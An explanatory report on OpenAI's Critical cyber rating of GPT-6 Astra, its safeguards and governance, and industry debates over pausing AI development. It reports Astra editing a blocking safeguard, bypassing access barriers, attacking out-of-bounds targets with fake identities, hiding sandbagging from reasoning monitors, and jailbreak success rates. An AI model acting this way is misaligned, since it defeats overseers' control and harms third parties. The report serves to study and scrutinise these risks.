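The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

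The first is that, with suitable tools, the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", which are working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. It must be able to do this "without human intervention" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning well-protected ones.

The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it "only a high level desired goal". OpenAI is concerned that one person with such a model could attack military or industrial systems, or that OpenAI's own systems could be the target.

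Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard". The 2025 version doesn't set out that standard, and its examples of safeguards are for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

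In practice, OpenAI slowed development and stopped parts of it. Besides the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack, it encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted who could use them. It also required Astra models to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The largest training run, for future versions of Astra, restarted four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

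OpenAI could reply that it had specified its new safeguards by then, which is all the framework requires. That is a fair reading, but it means OpenAI can end a halt by setting itself a standard that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated tests and long, expert-supervised trials. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI discounts this result because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled.

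OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra wrote full attacks in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. During the attempts, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led trials come closest to the first condition. OpenAI gave Astra source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into a widely used browser. The experts watched for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial on a well-protected operating system, it found a way within 12 hours to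 gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account.

In another test directly relevant to containment, OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses in its own systems, including proxies that control network traffic. Astra broke through 10, including one of three proxies, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through only one challenge. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on any one of these programs, because containers and virtual machines surround them.

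This evidence arguably falls short of the threshold's wording, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular, the outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating and avoid the extra duties during development. It chose the stricter Critical rating, which is some evidence of good faith.

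### The people who could have stopped the release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the most power over a release. Under the framework, he or someone he designates appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The group receives one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. Leadership then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

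Astra went through these steps. The group made a recommendation, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee was formed in May 2024 and oversees major releases. The framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release in advance.

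The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when the company restructured in October 2025. Under the same terms, the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's thresholds would permit it.

OpenAI's own history is a reason to doubt that such powers would hold up in a dispute. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its clear authority to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Their departure would have left the board with little to govern, and Altman returned within days.

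The precedent is imperfect because the dispute was not over a particular model, and a review by the law firm WilmerHale later found that concern about product safety had not caused the firing. But a committee that blocked a major release would face the same staff and investors, many of whom would lose money from the delay.

OpenAI published its first framework the month after the crisis. It placed the board at the top of the hierarchy, but the chief executive already appointed the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. OpenAI has since gained a safety committee with written power to stop a release. The chief executive still chooses his advisers and makes the first decision, so the committee has to overrule him if it disagrees.

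### Safeguards against hackers

OpenAI had to guard against customers using Astra for attacks, so it trained the model to refuse forbidden requests and added classifiers that check conversations and can block an answer. One type of classifier reads patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and can give them a version of Astra that refuses more requests.

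In a test of jailbreak prompts seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the comparison favors Astra, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

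A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one prompt in twelve works. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone.

With the other safeguards switched on, jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced a working attack on ExploitBench. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the model to help write exploits. It says it has added protections against these and is still testing those protections. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably remain, and it aims to make finding them slow and difficult.

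### The restricted tier

OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to a list of approved customers that summer, but it released Astra broadly and restricted only the model's most advanced hacking skills. It offered these first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more security teams through its Daybreak Blue programme. Organisations can apply for their staff, and individuals can apply after proving their identity. Users must also turn on stronger account security.

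What Astra will do depends heavily on the tier. Security teams often write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real before they repair it. In OpenAI's test, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits, and Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests, many of which fell outside the programme's purpose.

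As with Fable and Mythos, the public and restricted versions differ more in their safeguards than in their underlying abilities. A good enough jailbreak of the public version could therefore unlock much of what OpenAI reserves for vetted users. OpenAI also warned that the strict public safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

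### Safeguards against Astra itself

OpenAI also had to consider the risk of an attack that no customer had requested, like the one at Hugging Face. It gave Astra the same decoy test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, had gone after off-limits targets 56% of the time. Astra never attacked a decoy, with its cyber safeguards also off. It still solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately, so it had not simply stopped working.

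OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like these, although its training did penalise cheating in other tasks. The test used only two kinds of decoy, and six days after the launch OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will be reliable elsewhere.

Astra did fail in other tests. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message in a simulated office task, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The test cases were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the surrounding controls.

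OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. "Serious" means something a reasonable user would strongly object to, which is usually far short of a catastrophe. In one case a user asked Astra to put unreviewed code on a live system. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, though OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

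OpenAI added a monitor to catch such behaviour after release. It reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs while the agent works, so some harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on launch day that Astra's written reasoning is also a less reliable guide to its behavior than Sol's. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on a test deliberately and to hide it. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming.

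This matters for release decisions, because a model that hid its abilities could receive too low a rating. There is no sign that Astra hid its abilities unprompted in its hacking tests, where it scored high enough to be rated Critical. Monitors that could also see its actions did much better at catching sabotage, and they detected every attack that researchers had told Astra to make on a decoy.

### What outside testers found

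Besides Irregular, the organisations that tested Astra before the launch included Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI; SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks; the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI); and four private red-teaming firms.

| Tester | Test | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 226 challenges to find and exploit flaws in real products | Not stated | Astra solved 86; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
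| Four private firms | Search for serious jailbreaks | On | None met OpenAI's criteria |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection, with up to 15 attempts per scenario | On | Estimated success rate of 8.5%, against 27% for Sol |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Not stated | 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol |
| AISI | Simulated hacking test with internet access apparently left on | Not stated | Out-of-bounds attacks in 60 of 499 runs |
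| SecureBio | Biology requests that the model should refuse | On | Astra refused 82.9%, against 66.2% for Sol |

AISI's result is the most awkward for OpenAI. In some runs, Astra tried to plant malicious code in unrelated open-source software and invented fake identities to win the developers' trust, though it could not reach any real systems. Its instructions had not said whether the internet was off limits, and its earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the testers made the ban on internet use more explicit, Astra behaved this way in only 2 of 500 runs.

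In a September 28 post, AISI added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet. Both statements can be true, because a model may obey clear prohibitions better and still act more freely in situations its instructions don't cover. But agents often work under incomplete instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone beyond their assigned task.

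It is hard to know how Astra would behave outside a simulation, because it often suspected that AISI's environment was fake. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The same problem weakens OpenAI's own favourable results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

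AISI also found that Astra had far more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI told the models to follow a rule about how to write their reasoning, Astra did so 93% of the time and Sol 48%. A model with that much control could leave incriminating details out of the reasoning a monitor reads, though AISI did not directly test whether Astra can evade a monitor.

### Whether the risk was low enough

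OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Under it, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm, the strength of the safeguards and the risk from models other companies have already released. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that, even for High models, it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

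Most of OpenAI's figures compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. They are good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse and better at respecting explicit limits. But a more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail. On the jailbreak test, Astra failed about a fifth as often as Sol. If each failure were ten times as harmful, the expected harm would double. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has published a real one, but OpenAI's conclusion depends on some such estimate.

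The case for release is stronger on misuse by customers than on unauthorised acts by Astra. A hacker has to get past several layers of safeguards that outside firms have attacked without serious success, and OpenAI holds the weights, so it can ban an account or withdraw the model. Protection against Astra's own actions relies more on its training and on monitoring. AISI found gaps in the training, and OpenAI reported that the monitoring had become less dependable.

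OpenAI's financial interest doesn't make its results false, and it published several that embarrassed it, including AISI's. That interest matters more for the parts outsiders can't check. OpenAI's full assessment of the safeguards is in an internal report, and the public summary leaves out details useful to attackers. Some secrecy is reasonable, but readers then have to trust the company's judgement of how much risk remains. The public evidence makes that judgement plausible but doesn't prove it.

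Outside critics had questioned the framework before Astra. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that it leaves OpenAI free to do very little to reduce risk. OpenAI did more than that for Astra, delaying the launch at considerable cost, but the framework does allow the chief executive to accept whatever risk remains. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for hacking (Fortune, 2026).

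An independent assessor could read the full internal report and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group seek outside opinions but doesn't require it to, and gives outsiders no power to delay a release.

The law adds only a limited check. OpenAI complies with California's rules through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so some of its promises may have no legal force.

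## Whether a developer can hold back while its rivals advance

By November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' newest models were too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

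Mills's sources worry that reinforcement learning makes models better at cheating as well as at their tasks, because a model that gets round a safeguard may earn a higher score. They also say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check the details, but the claim about hidden reasoning fits the published tests of GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning was a poorer guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's.

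The employees disagree about what to do. Some would keep the strongest models for internal use only. A variant would keep the models inside the company but sell their abilities through narrow products for business, science or mathematics. Others want to stop training new models.

A narrow product is a little like the oracle in old thought experiments. A customer might send in a mathematical problem and get back a proof, but could not direct the model to do anything else. This would prevent a good deal of misuse but, as with the oracle, some answers would be much harder to check than a proof. Neither narrow products nor internal use addresses what the model might do inside the company. Stopping training would prevent new dangers of that kind, but it is the most expensive option for a company whose rivals carry on.

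OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face showed that Anthropic is right about this, because a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release carried out most of the attack. But if a model is unsafe even inside the company, that is a reason to restrict its internal use too, or not to train it, rather than a reason to release it.

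### What an unreleased model already does

In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" to write code, act as agents and generate data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

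Unreleased models have also done some of the most impressive work in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

A company that withholds a model gives up the income from it but can still use it to build the next one. Holding back a release is therefore much easier than holding back development, at least for a company with enough money. Withholding models could also widen the gap between the AI companies and everyone else, because only the companies' own staff would have the strongest research tools.

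Outsiders learn little about the models that developers hold back. Developers publish system cards at release, so an unreleased model may never have one. Anthropic described Model 2 in one of the risk reports that its safety framework requires. The framework provides for outside review of some of these reports and lets the company redact them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but does not require them to publish these summaries.

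Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These outsiders can see far more than a reader of a risk report can. However, they have this access because Anthropic invited them, and no law gives them the power to stop the company from using a model.

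### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic wrote that its first safety framework, from 2023, implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The requirement, which Anthropic has since dropped, did not depend on what other companies did.

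Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the rule that said when the company must pause, though it can still decide to do so. Anthropic now begins the framework with recommendations for the whole industry, then commits itself to a safety roadmap and to writing risk reports. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the new framework three more times by the end of May.

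Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

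Competition was always the obvious threat to a promise to pause. Such a promise matters most when pausing would let a rival get ahead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it faced that situation. But a company that no longer intends to keep a promise does less harm by saying so than by breaking it silently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for replacing firm commitments with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable, but credits it for admitting the change.

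Six months later, the two companies' rules may have affected their decisions. OpenAI's written rules still required it to halt development of a Critical model, and in August it slowed work on Astra. That same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI had also just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, which could also explain the slowdown.

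On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published a statement attacking the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

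The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. They disagree about a great deal, and they include both Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

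Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced and explained on its website. The charge of racing also applies to its competitors, as the statement's preamble acknowledges. The statement objects that only Anthropic presents itself as the safe company while racing. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic had a large financial interest in its reputation that week.

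In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than outside it, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he gives no figures to compare the two effects.

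The November essay also announced that Anthropic was holding back, though no rule required it to. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters against misuse, and had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January.

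Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose much of its lead in six weeks. Investors didn't seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any delay for safety.

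### A model of the race

Anthropic's argument from February depends on how rivals respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

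The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team that skips every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is large, skipping precautions gains little by comparison.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

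Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. The reasoning for n teams goes like this:

1. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.
2. One team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
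3. Its own victory is worth s to it on average, and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the better chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
4. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now more likely to end in disaster. This costs it ε/n.
5. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(ne).

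If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. Increasing the number of teams to five lowers each team's choice to s = 1/5 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

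| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every case compared. A team that knows it is weak can see it will probably lose unless it takes fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

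Reducing enmity greatly lowers the risk. With two ignorant teams, halving it removes the danger completely, because a team that cuts its precautions then gains no more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the added risk of disaster. Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies, so the percentages show how the risk changes but can't be used as forecasts.

### How well the model fits today's developers

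Several companies are competing, and precautions slow them down. OpenAI's new monitors use computing power. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

The companies also know a good deal about each other because they publish test results with each release. Their situation is therefore closer to the table's last column than to its first, although some information about unreleased models stays private.

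The race model's single finish line doesn't match AI development well, because developers release new AI systems every few months and a company that falls behind can catch up. Developers can also respond to each other's precautions as they go, which teams in the model can't do. A single finish line would make more sense if AI began to improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch the leader, which many of Anthropic's critics fear.

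Real failures also vary in severity. OpenAI's agents did serious damage in July, and the company then paused and added safeguards. Teams in the race model never get a warning like this that falls short of disaster. The race model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won the race.

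Enmity also varies from one pair of developers to another, but the model assumes it is the same for every pair. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he has found common ground with Sam Altman of OpenAI on slowing down. His enmity towards a Chinese developer is presumably higher than towards an American one.

Safety may also help a team to compete. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. Customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. This gives companies a reason to prevent everyday failures, but much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, since customers may never have seen one.

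The model gives Anthropic's February argument less support than one might expect. In the model, a team that leaves the race makes the world safer because the remaining teams have less reason to cut corners. Under the formula for ignorant teams, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams drops out. If one of two drops out, the danger disappears because the other has no rival.

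Anthropic could reply that in the model, all the teams are equally careful. If Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, and they would cut the same corners whether or not it competed, then a reckless team is more likely to win if Anthropic drops out. The argument for dropping the promise therefore depends on Anthropic being more careful than OpenAI, Google and the others. The signers of the November statement reject that claim, and a company is a poor judge of whether it is more careful than its rivals.

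### Asking for a common brake

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them into joint projects, and making agreements under which every team takes more precautions than it would choose alone. In July 2026 Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. To avoid the race, both sides need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

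In a letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

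The open letter from frontier lab employees was easy to sign because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it and said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter was still useful, because nobody can agree on a slowdown at short notice without some way to check who is complying.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary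 accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

On November 30 Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own:

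| Part of the plan | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | One whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers who can block training and release | Lets outsiders test models, without a veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Hosts METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
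| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps to improve the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above set levels of ability without matching safeguards | Has paused some releases and delayed training |

The law would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each model before it speeds up work on its successor. The wait would restrict internal use, which a release rule does not cover. In Anthropic's own version, staff may use a new model during the wait for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. This limit will be hard to enforce, because a coding agent that repairs a safety test can also repair a training program. An evaluator inside the company would be much more likely to notice a violation than a regulator outside it.

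A 14-day wait is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude models before AI reaches a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add a year to a year and a half, but this would make a real difference only if companies didn't use the time to prepare a bigger jump.

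Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He prefers blocking training until safeguards are ready, because that gives companies a reason to develop them quickly. He suggests that a federal body could decide when a pause is necessary. He thinks companies can't achieve this alone, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic made a similar argument in February for dropping a promise, but Amodei now uses it to ask for a law.

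OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant company can afford but a start-up can't. He adds that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

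The second objection seems mistaken, because Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier. The point about fixed costs is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to start paying for audits and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor.

The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic's version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so the leader has to wait while a company catching up may continue. A law with the same wording would reduce Anthropic's lead whenever it was ahead.

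In September, Sacks said companies were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability spares small companies the cost of seeking permission. But it makes a company pay only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

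Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects that Amodei called for everyone to slow down while his own company was winning it. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The November plan partly meets this concern because it would let government testers block a model. But the thresholds would matter most, and the companies know more about them than any legislator does.

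### The limit of a national slowdown

A law in one country wouldn't apply to developers elsewhere. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If Chinese developers didn't wait and nothing else changed, American developers could wait 60 to 90 days between two and six times before losing that lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, and wants tighter export controls to slow China down.

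Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks this isn't nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

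Much of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A few months of extra care per model might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, those months would use up the lead before anyone had solved the problem. An agreement with China would help in either case, though Amodei welcomes a much smaller step in his essay, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

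## How the US government restricted new models in June 2026

Amodei's November plan would give government testers the legal power to block a model. The US government had already restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although Congress had passed no law for doing so. It used an export-control power against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. Both actions came within four weeks of an executive order that made the review of new models voluntary.

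### The order of June 2

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded a rule that required AI companies to give the government their safety tests. His administration returned to the subject because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". He signed a version of the order on June 2 without a ceremony.

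An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if some existing law gives the president that power. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials.
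3. If the model is above the threshold, it is a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a wait before public release instead.

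The same section of the order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use the section as the basis for a licensing scheme, but agencies keep all the powers they already have under acts of Congress. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

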